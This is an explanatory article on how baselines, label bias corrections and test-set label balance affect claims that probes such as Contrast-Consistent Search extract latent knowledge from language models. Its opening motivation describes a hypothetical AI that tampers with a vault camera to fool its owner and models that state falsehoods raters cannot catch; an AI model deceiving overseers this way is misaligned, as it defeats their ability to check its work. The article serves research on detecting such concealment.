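# How baselines and label balance affect claims of latent knowledge extraction from language models

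## What it means to extract knowledge a model does not state

Latent knowledge is information that a language model holds internally but does not reliably give in its ordinary answers. Elicitation is any procedure meant to draw out a model's knowledge. Researchers may reword the question, add worked examples to the prompt, train the model further (fine-tuning), or examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer instead of the answer itself. Several of these methods have scored higher than plain questioning, and their developers took the difference as a sign of knowledge missing from the plain answers. The size of the difference depends on the baseline, which is the simpler method used for comparison, and on the share of test questions whose correct answer is "Yes".

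People want these methods mainly for questions that humans cannot judge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system searches for actions that it predicts will leave the camera showing the diamond in place. Some of those actions swap in a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must have accounted for the tampering to predict the image, but the owner sees only a diamond. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trace a similar problem to how language models are trained. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained to produce text people rate highly may state falsehoods that the raters cannot detect.

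Developers have to test such a method on different questions whose answers are known, and hope that the result carries over. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that if it does not, the failure may go unnoticed, because nobody has the answers that would reveal it.

### Answers, activations and probes

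A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To put a yes-no question to it, a researcher ends the prompt where the answer should begin and compares two of those probabilities, the one for "Yes" and the one for "No". The higher one is the answer. With no examples in the prompt and no correction afterwards, this is raw zero-shot. It helps to write the comparison as a score:

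s(x) = log P("Yes" | x) − log P("No" | x)

Raw zero-shot answers "Yes" whenever the score s(x) is above zero. If "Yes" has probability 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, the score is log(0.30/0.10), about 1.1, and the answer is "Yes". The score carries more information than the answer, since scores of 0.2 and 6 both give "Yes" although the model favours that word far more strongly in the second case. A model may also favour one answer word whatever the question, which is known as label bias. If that word is "Yes", the model's scores for false statements can be above zero but still below its scores for true ones.

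The model computes these probabilities from numbers called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, a transformer holds a list of activations for every token, and each layer adds its results to the list, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers. The last list determines the answer, and in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) write the score for a forced choice between the two words as a weighted sum of these final activations, s(x) = u · h(x), where the weights u come from the model's output layer.

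A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a true-or-false question it computes

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train it, a researcher runs the model over statements of known truth, records the activations at one layer and one token, and adjusts w and b until p comes close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model itself stays as it was. On a new statement the probe answers "true" if p exceeds 0.5. Compared with s(x), the probe has a good deal of freedom. It can use any layer, and training fits both its weights and, through b, its cut-off, while raw zero-shot has to make do with the weights u and a cut-off of zero. Some probes need no labels: Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS),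 the method of Burns and colleagues, trains on pairs in which one question appears once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".

### Measures of success

The cases in later sections use five measures. "Positive" below means an example of whichever label the classifier is looking for.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | Of 100 scripts, 10 are malicious; calling every script harmless gives 90% |
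| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on each label separately, then averaged | The same classifier: (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one | Positives score 3 and 1, negatives 2 and 0; three of four pairs are in order, so 0.75 |
| Supervised ceiling | Score of a method trained on correct labels, used as an upper reference point | A probe trained with labels reaches 80%, so 80% is the ceiling for one trained without |
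| Gap recovered | (method − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline) | (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 50% |

AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing. It does not depend on a cut-off, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged, though the same shift can change accuracy a lot.

Gap recovered was introduced as "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, which served as the ceiling. Later work on elicitation uses zero-shot accuracy as the baseline instead of the weak model's performance. Flaws in the zero-shot prompt then affect the ratio, because a lower baseline yields a higher percentage for any method below the ceiling.

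### The claim and its rival explanations

Researchers usually claim to have extracted latent knowledge when method M scores higher than baseline B on the same test set, and they infer that M reached knowledge that B missed. Burns and colleagues reported that CCS beat zero-shot answers by four percentage points on average, across six models and ten datasets. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) concludes that models "know more than they say" because a linear model on their activations, fitted to a few dozen labelled samples, often estimates economic statistics better than their written answers do. The inference is sound if M and B differ only in how well they reach the model's knowledge, but they tend to differ in other ways too, any of which can produce a gap by itself.

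A badly placed threshold is the simplest of these. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises with a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidates were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "Yes" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. A probe on its activations, tested on forms of argument absent from its training, separated valid from altered conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's own Yes–No score had an AUROC of 0.887, so comparing the probe only with the model's answers would exaggerate how much knowledge is missing from its output. The answers did not reflect the score's ranking because all 1,200 scores were above the cut-off of zero, with their average 4.6 standard deviations above it. Moving the cut-off to about 2.9, a value fitted on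 other forms of argument, raised accuracy to 81%.

This example also shows how to find out why a model's answers are no better than chance. If the Yes–No score still ranks the examples well, the threshold is wrong, and adjusting that one number fixes the answers. If the probe ranks them well but the score does not, the activations contain information that does not reach the output, which is concealment in the proper sense. If neither ranks them well, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover. This was the case on a harder task about positions in a maze, where the score reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On the logic task, some concealment remained after accounting for the threshold, though much less than the first comparison suggested. The probe led the score by 0.076 in the smallest model, 0.010 in one with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 in one with 8 billion.

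A poor prompt can also keep a model from stating what it knows. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put examples with random labels before the question. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show the task and the expected form of answer. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. The experiment was a check on Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The prompts in the ICM code also ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot results a little and random-label results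 more.

M may also have labels that the baseline lacks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses fifty questions with known answers, averages the difference in activations between right and wrong answers, and scores new answers along the resulting direction. On factual tests the direction beat zero-shot scoring by up to 32 percentage points, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 38 to 52. The zero-shot baseline had no labelled examples. It also scored each option as a continuation of the question without showing the model the other options, so the prompt may explain part of the gap. A later version of the paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, compares the direction with prompts that list the options by letter, and the direction mostly does worse. The concern about labels applies only partly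 to the economic estimates. *Revealing economic facts* also reports that the linear model, after training on some quantities, estimated others for which it had no labels better than the written answers did.

A probe trained on enough labels may learn to compute the answer from whatever the activations contain. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this with a control task, which involves assigning random labels to the same inputs, retraining the probe, and subtracting its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels and 70% on random ones has a margin of only 20 points.

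The control does not catch every shortcut, because visible features of the text may predict the real labels. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest prompt-based baseline, a difference within the noise of the experiment. Fine-tuning may also teach a model something new, so a supervised ceiling can exceed what the model knew beforehand. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models trained on correct labels scored roughly ten points higher with about 30,000 training examples than with 2,000, and they think the larger runs probably added new knowledge.

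Some gains remain even against a demanding baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a detector that already used the information in the outputs raised AUROC by between 0.0016 and 0.0596, and all four confidence intervals were above zero. Gains also vary with the task. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) finds that probes of open models beat prompts at recognising rhetorical analogies but only match them on analogies between stories, so a result on one task is weak evidence about another.

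### Two ways in which a prior correction inflates a claim

Label proportions should be considered separately from labels, because a method can use them without any labelled examples. A prior correction shifts a classifier's scores or its threshold to match an assumed share of each label. Papers on prompting call this step "calibration", so zero-shot answers corrected this way are called calibrated zero-shot answers, though the term does not mean that the model's probabilities are accurate. In the logic experiment, setting the cut-off at the median score made half of the answers "Yes" and gave 81.0% accuracy, the same as a cut-off fitted on labelled examples. The only outside information this required was that half of the conclusions were valid.

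A method may correct its cut-off between "Yes" and "No" when the baseline does not. CCS subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" versions and of the "No" versions separately, which in effect moves its cut-off to the middle of its own scores. Raw zero-shot has no such step. In the averages Burns and colleagues reported, raw zero-shot reached 62.8%, calibrated zero-shot 67.2%, CCS 71.2%, and a probe trained on labels, which they treated as the ceiling, 83.7%. CCS therefore gains 8.4 points over raw zero-shot, or 40% of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling, but only 4.0 points over calibrated zero-shot, or 24% of the gap. Burns and colleagues had seen the problem, so they used the calibrated baseline from the start and reported the smaller gain as their headline figure.

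That baseline does not address the other route, in which both methods take the correction from the test set. Burns and colleagues balanced their data so that each label was equally common, and set the zero-shot threshold so that the predictions also split evenly. This threshold assumes that the labels are evenly split, which is true of a balanced test set by construction. The comparison between M and B may then be fair while both accuracies are higher than either method would reach in use. Canavan and colleagues point to the search for malicious code, where most available examples are likely to be harmless. If 10 scripts in 1,000 are malicious, a method that splits its answers evenly flags 500 scripts, at least 490 of them wrongly, and its accuracy cannot exceed 51% however well it ranks the scripts. Someone who knew the true share could move the threshold to flag only 10, but for questions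 that humans cannot judge, there may be no labelled sample from which to estimate that share.

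## Correcting a model's bias towards one answer

Researchers were correcting label bias in language models before anyone applied such corrections to latent knowledge. They encountered the problem in GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 that could perform a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Its accuracy depended on details that should not have mattered. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four labelled film reviews and asked it to label others "Positive" or "Negative". Reordering the four examples could change its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

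They traced the instability to three sources of label bias. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels that were near its end. The second preference could outweigh the first. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were. The third source was the label words themselves. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and it tended to predict label names more often if they were common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). Raw zero-shot prompts contain no examples, so only the third source can affect them.

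All three had similar effects, raising or lowering the probability of one label across inputs. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability of "Positive" above the usual cut-off of 0.5. Moving the cut-off to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94% with the same probabilities.

### Contextual calibration

Finding the cut-off of 0.68 took labelled reviews, which someone who relies on a few examples in a prompt may not have. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the bias from an input with no content, a procedure they named contextual calibration after the zeroing of instruments such as voltmeters. It has three steps:

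1. Keep the prompt as it is, but put "N/A" where the test question would go.
2. Record the probability the model gives to each label.
3. For each real question, divide the probability of each label by the recorded one, and answer with the label that has the larger result.

In their example, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive and a 38.2% chance of being negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". The raw zero-shot answer would be "Positive". Dividing each probability by the one for "N/A" gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". A review now needs more than 61.8% to count as positive. Contextual calibration therefore subtracts s("N/A") from every Yes–No score s(x) and keeps the cut-off at zero.

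The procedure uses no labels and no test questions. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker that stands for a hidden word. With no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics, from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14-topic dataset and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews. Accuracy stayed at 57.8% on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The corrected 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2% on news topics, 19.3 points above the uncorrected 175-billion-parameter model.

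The result depends somewhat on which empty input is used. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. Correcting with "N/A" alone raised it to 74.2%, with "the" to 69.1% and with "the man." to 79.4%. Every input tested improved accuracy on this task, including random strings of letters, but finding this out required labelled data.

### Corrections that use the test questions

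Text from a particular field can itself push a model towards one label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, whether random English words were hateful or neutral. The model had no clear preference, but when the random words came from a dataset of tweets about hate speech, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. An input such as "N/A" does not reveal this preference.

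Their remedy, domain-context calibration, makes its empty inputs from words in the unlabelled test questions. It randomly draws as many words as the average question contains and records the model's label probabilities for the resulting text. It does this 20 times, averages the probabilities, and divides the model's label probabilities for each test question by those averages, as contextual calibration does. Across 24 datasets, with eight examples in the prompt, this raised the average macro-F1 score, which gives each label equal weight, by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. On three tweet datasets with no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 56.0 without correction, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration.

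Domain-context calibration assumes that all labels are equally common, because it treats any preference on the jumbled words as an error. This assumption suits the hate-speech dataset, whose two classes are nearly equal in size. But Fei and colleagues also describe a model that favours "sick" over "healthy" on medical text, because such text is mostly about people with health problems. In a clinic where most notes are about sick patients, this preference would be partly right, and removing it would reduce accuracy. The test set's label balance can also affect the correction, because if most examples have the same label, most of the jumbled words will come from those examples.

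In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) use real, unlabelled test questions instead of artificial inputs. They run the model on a batch of these questions, average each label's log-probability over the batch, and subtract that average from the label's log-probability on each question. With two labels, this sets the cut-off at the mean of the scores s(x) over the batch. About ten questions were enough for a good estimate. Across 13 language tasks, with one example of each label in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one.

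After this subtraction, the labels have equal average scores. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) state in *RBCorr* that an unbiased model should give the options equal average log-probabilities as long as the dataset is balanced. If 90% of the correct answers are "No", a good model's average score should favour "No", and batch calibration removes that preference together with the bias. Zhou and colleagues also tried using labelled examples to set the strength of the correction. This raised accuracy by a further one point on average, and by a further nine on one entailment dataset, so removing the whole average is not always best.

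The crudest correction is to force an even split between "Yes" and "No" answers, as Burns and colleagues did for their calibrated zero-shot baseline. This means placing the cut-off at the median score, which requires the model's score on every test question and assumes that exactly half of the correct answers are "Yes".

### Where the empty input fails

In an entailment task, the model judges whether one text follows from another or, as in the QNLI dataset, whether a sentence answers a question. Contextual calibration puts a filler in both slots of the prompt, and if the filler is "N/A", the two texts are identical. A text follows trivially from itself, so the model may have a good reason to answer "entailment". On QNLI, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the smaller PaLM 2 from 81.2% to 56.9%, while batch calibration gave 82.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that contextual calibration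 did badly because it corrected for a preference that the model showed on the identical fillers but not on real questions.

Contextual calibration can also help, even on QNLI, where it raised the larger PaLM 2's accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%. Bhatt and Ivanova applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and gained 11.7 points on SNLI and 8.7 on MNLI, two other entailment datasets. Batch calibration gained less on SNLI, 4.3 points. But on multiple-choice questions with four options, where the same model's raw answers were already fairly evenly spread across the options, contextual calibration lost between 9.5 and 14.0 points.

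Wider surveys are less favourable to contextual calibration than the GPT-3 results. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) measured ten models on 279 tasks and found that contextual calibration improved accuracy little or not at all, and made label bias considerably worse in models trained to follow instructions. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt held few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-trained models when the prompt held eight or more. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested two open models on detecting anomalies in computer logs, using a set in which half the logs were anomalous. Neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently made the predictions more evenly split between the two labels.

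A calibrated baseline can therefore be weaker than a raw one. Skipping the correction would overstate a new method's gain, and so would comparing the method only with contextual calibration on a task where the empty input gives a misleading estimate of the model's bias.

### Label bias in current models

Much of this work used models that are now several years old, but Bhatt and Ivanova also found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-no questions when they tested 12 newer open models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Larger models and instruction-trained ones usually had more even answers. The wording of a question also affects the balance of answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, and reports that turning neutral questions with options A and B into English yes-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to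 "no" by between 31% and 203%.

The most direct measurements on recent commercial models come from Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements with words such as "probably" and "might", and had the models answer directly, with reasoning switched off where possible. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "Yes" and questions whose correct answer was "No". Only nine models scored above 50% on both. At the extreme, Qwen3-0.6B was 84 points more accurate on the "Yes" questions.

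Some of these gaps come from how the questions are phrased. Claude Opus 4.7 was 25 points less accurate on "Yes" questions than on "No" questions overall, but half of the question types contained a negation, such as "Is it false that...?". Without the negated questions, it got 89.2% of the "Yes" questions and 87.0% of the "No" questions right, which is almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still leaned towards "Yes" on the plain questions (99.4% accuracy on "Yes" questions and 64.8% on "No" questions), and GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards "No" (67.1% and 88.7%). The direction and size of the bias depend on the model and the wording, so a measurement for one combination can't be reused for another.

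A preference for "Yes" may also have several components. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. He asked each model whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, swapped the printed order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. Every configuration showed at least one kind of bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly favoured the word "no" and, less strongly, the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference between the words but favoured the affirmative verdict, whatever its label, by 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Swapping the answer words would not expose that preference. Huang measured consistency because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers. The biases may differ in size on factual questions.

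### The prior-shift identity

The corrections above share a formula that is older than language models. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, consider a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then applied to a population in which few are sick. They assume a prior shift: the share of each label changes, while examples within each label stay alike. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of seeing example x within label y in the old data is

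p_old(x|y) = p_old(y|x) · p_old(x) / p_old(y)

and the same equation holds for the new data. Since p(x|y) has not changed, the two right-hand sides are equal. The terms p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the same for every label, so they affect only the overall scale, which leaves

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · p_new(y) / p_old(y)

The new probability of each class is proportional to its old probability times the ratio of its new share of the population to its old share. Suppose a classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of being sick, and 50% of the old population was sick but 10% of the new one is. The weight for "sick" is 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16, and the weight for "healthy" is 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives a 31% chance that the patient is sick.

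With two labels, the identity adds the same constant to the log-odds of every example, so it moves the cut-off but not AUROC.

Contextual calibration is the case in which the new shares are equal. It uses the model's probability for each label given "N/A" as the old share and one half as the new one, so each probability is multiplied by 0.5/p(y|"N/A"). The 0.5 is the same for both labels and cancels, leaving the division in step 3. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) states this connection and notes that earlier corrections typically assume equal shares. It also assumes equal shares but estimates the old share differently, by having the model generate 100 new examples in the style of the prompt and averaging the label probabilities it gives them.

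The same work tests whether a prior shift describes label bias well. On film reviews, GPT-2 XL ranked positive above negative examples with an average AUROC above 0.95, whichever examples were in the prompt, but its F1 score, which depends on the cut-off, barely reached 0.8. This is good evidence that the ranking remains accurate despite the bias and that the cut-off is wrong. It is weaker evidence for the identity, which also requires accurate probabilities, because stretching or squeezing all the scores would not change AUROC.

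### A worked example

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed within each label, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is b + 1 for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and b − 1 for "No" questions, where b is the label bias. If b is 1.5, the means are 2.5 and 0.5. Raw zero-shot, with its cut-off at zero, gets 99.4% of the "Yes" questions right but only 30.9% of the "No" questions. On balanced labels, its accuracy is 65.1%.

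Subtracting the bias moves the cut-off to 1.5, halfway between the means. Accuracy is then 84.1% on both labels, while AUROC stays at 92.1%. A probe that scored 86% on this test set would beat the raw zero-shot answers by 21 points and the corrected answers by 2, so about 19 of those 21 points are due to the cut-off.

Now let "Yes" be correct in only 10% of cases and leave everything else unchanged. The methods that agreed on balanced labels come apart:

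| Rule | Accuracy, 50% "Yes" | Cut-off, 10% "Yes" | Accuracy, 10% "Yes" | Answered "Yes", 10% "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zero-shot | 65.1% | 0 | 37.7% | 72.2% |
| Bias subtracted exactly | 84.1% | 1.5 | 84.1% | 22.7% |
| Mean score (batch calibration) | 84.1% | 0.7 | 61.8% | 47.5% |
| Median score (forced 50/50) | 84.1% | 0.63 | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Always "No" | 50.0% | none | 90.0% | 0% |
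| Best cut-off for the true share | 84.1% | 2.6 | 93.0% | 6.2% |

As "Yes" becomes rarer, the best cut-off rises, because a rare answer should require stronger evidence. But the mean and median of the scores fall, because more of the scores come from "No" questions. Batch calibration and the forced split therefore lower the cut-off when it should rise. On 1,000 questions, 100 of which have the answer "Yes", the forced split gets 97 of those 100 right but also answers "Yes" to 403 of the other 900. Correcting with an exact estimate of the bias avoids that error but still does worse than always answering "No", because it treats the two answers as equally likely.

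Bhatt and Ivanova propose a correction that comes close to this exact estimate. They average the log-probabilities over about 100 calibration questions, chosen so that each answer is equally common. In the example, the mean score on such a sample is 1.5 regardless of the test set's label balance, so it measures only the bias. However, choosing a balanced sample requires labels.

The best cut-off follows from the identity. For these distributions, the log of the ratio between the two likelihoods is 2(s − b), and "Yes" is the better answer when this exceeds log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. The cut-off is therefore 1.5 + 2.2/2, or 2.6. Treating s − b itself as the log-odds would put the cut-off at 3.7 and lower accuracy by about two points, to 91.1%, even with exactly the right bias and label share. The identity therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

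### The most a forced even split can achieve

The 59.4% in the table is close to a limit that holds for any classifier. Let π be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes", and q the share to which the classifier answers "Yes". Write FP for the share of all questions that wrongly get "Yes" and FN for the share that wrongly get "No". Correct "Yes" answers count towards both q and π, so they cancel in the difference:

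q − π = FP − FN

The total error is FP + FN, which cannot be smaller than the absolute value of FP − FN. Accuracy is therefore at most 1 − |q − π|, and with q fixed at one half,

accuracy ≤ 1 − |π − 0.5|

With 10% "Yes" the limit is 60%, which a classifier that ranks every question perfectly would reach. The imperfect scores in the example come within a point of it, so accuracy under a forced split is almost no use for judging how good the ranking is when the labels are this uneven. Always giving the more common answer has an accuracy of 0.5 + |π − 0.5|, which is more accurate than even a perfect ranking with a forced split whenever "Yes" makes up less than 25% or more than 75% of the correct answers.

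The forced split loses little accuracy when the labels are closer to balanced. If 40% of the correct answers in the worked example are "Yes", the forced split reaches 81.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the best cut-off.

Someone who doesn't know the label share can try to estimate it from unlabelled data. Saerens and colleagues start from the old shares, correct every probability with the identity, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new shares, and repeat until the shares stop changing. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on balanced classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share gave 94.0%. Their network had learned from labelled examples, so its old shares were known and its probabilities were fairly accurate.

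A prompted language model offers neither advantage. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the procedure is guaranteed to find the true shares only if the classifier's probabilities are fully accurate. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that when the procedure was tried on language models, its estimates were so unstable that accuracy fell well below that of the uncorrected answers. Borrowing a correction from questions with known answers is also unreliable. When Bhatt and Ivanova transferred corrections between datasets of the same question type, only 22% kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias.

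## Contrast-Consistent Search compared with prompts, random probes and principal components

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) searches a model's activations, without labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and tested it on models from 2019 to 2021, so its scores are dated. They are still useful because other researchers later compared CCS with baselines that the original experiments had left out, and each baseline accounts for a different part of the gain.

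### From contrast pairs to an answer

CCS needs questions with two possible answers. It turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which is which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token, φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

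The most obvious difference between φ⁺ and φ⁻ comes from the last word. CCS removes it by subtracting the average of all "Yes" activations from each φ⁺ and the average of all "No" activations from each φ⁻, so that both groups have the same average. From here on, φ⁺ and φ⁻ stand for the activations after this subtraction.

A linear probe, p(φ) = σ(θ·φ + b), then gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities in a pair, training adjusts θ and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

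loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the loss also has a confidence term, the square of the smaller probability, which is small only if one probability is near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both it is 0.25, and with 0.9 for both it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Burns and colleagues train ten probes from different random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels.

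To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and says "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. This happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Since σ always rises with its input and b is the same for both texts, the rule simplifies to

answer "Yes" if θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0

The bias b affects training but not the answers, which depend only on the direction θ. Random probes and principal components, two of the baselines below, can use the same rule with a different θ, so comparing them with CCS tests only the choice of direction.

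A CCS probe that gives low probabilities to true statements and high ones to false statements can have the same loss as one that does the reverse. CCS therefore sorts the questions into two groups without establishing which group is "Yes".

### The published scores

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, entailment, story completion, question answering and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest, COPA), with equal numbers of each label. They used 60% of the examples to train the probes and 40% to test them, and averaged their results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

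| Model | Raw zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Gain over raw | Gain over calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | +9.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | +16.1 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | +5.3 | +1.7 |
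| Mean of these five | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% | +8.4 | +4.0 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 87.9% | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% | −10.3 | −12.9 |

The headline gain of 4 points is measured against calibrated answers, so subtracting a threshold effect from it would count that effect twice. Later summaries make this mistake easy. For example, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) labels the 67.2% accuracy of calibrated answers simply as "zero-shot".

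Whether CCS improves RoBERTa's accuracy depends on the baseline, since it scores 2.0 points above raw zero-shot but 2.2 points below calibrated zero-shot. On T5, CCS beats calibrated zero-shot by 12.7 points, which is 63% of the total gain across the five models. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points.

T5 also had the most room for improvement, since its calibrated answers were barely more accurate than guesses, while a probe trained with labels reached 84.6%. In UnifiedQA, a T5 model further trained to answer questions, calibrated answers reached 80.4% and CCS added only 1.7 points. This suggests that much of what CCS found in T5 was information the model had not learned to express as an answer. That fits the definition of latent knowledge, but ordinary training on question answering seems to be enough for the model to express most of it.

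The average excludes T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets and some of the test examples, which made its answers better than they would be on new questions. Excluding it was reasonable, but including it would reduce the gain over calibrated zero-shot to 1.2 points. T0's calibrated answers also matched the supervised ceiling, leaving no gap for Contrast-Consistent Search to close. The abstract mentions six models, but the 4% gain is an average over five.

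Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of their average accuracies is at most 0.8 points, based on 3,800 independent test examples. This is good evidence that another sample of questions from the same datasets would again favour CCS. This error does not include the variation between models, which is much larger. If we treat the five models as a sample, the average gain of 4.0 points has a standard error of about 2.5, so the result for a sixth model would have been hard to predict.

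CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording than calibrated zero-shot prompting. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

### Where the probe reads

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting false or absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The resulting 12.9-point gap suggests that the model's internal representations can contain correct answers even when its outputs are wrong.

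The other results make that interpretation less certain. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to unusual text instead of imitating falsehoods. The prefix hardly affected most of the other models, and the average calibrated accuracy of the five fell only from 67.2% to 65.4%. The results also depended heavily on which part of the model the probe's activations came from. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS was robust with encoder activations, but with decoder activations its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in zero-shot accuracy.

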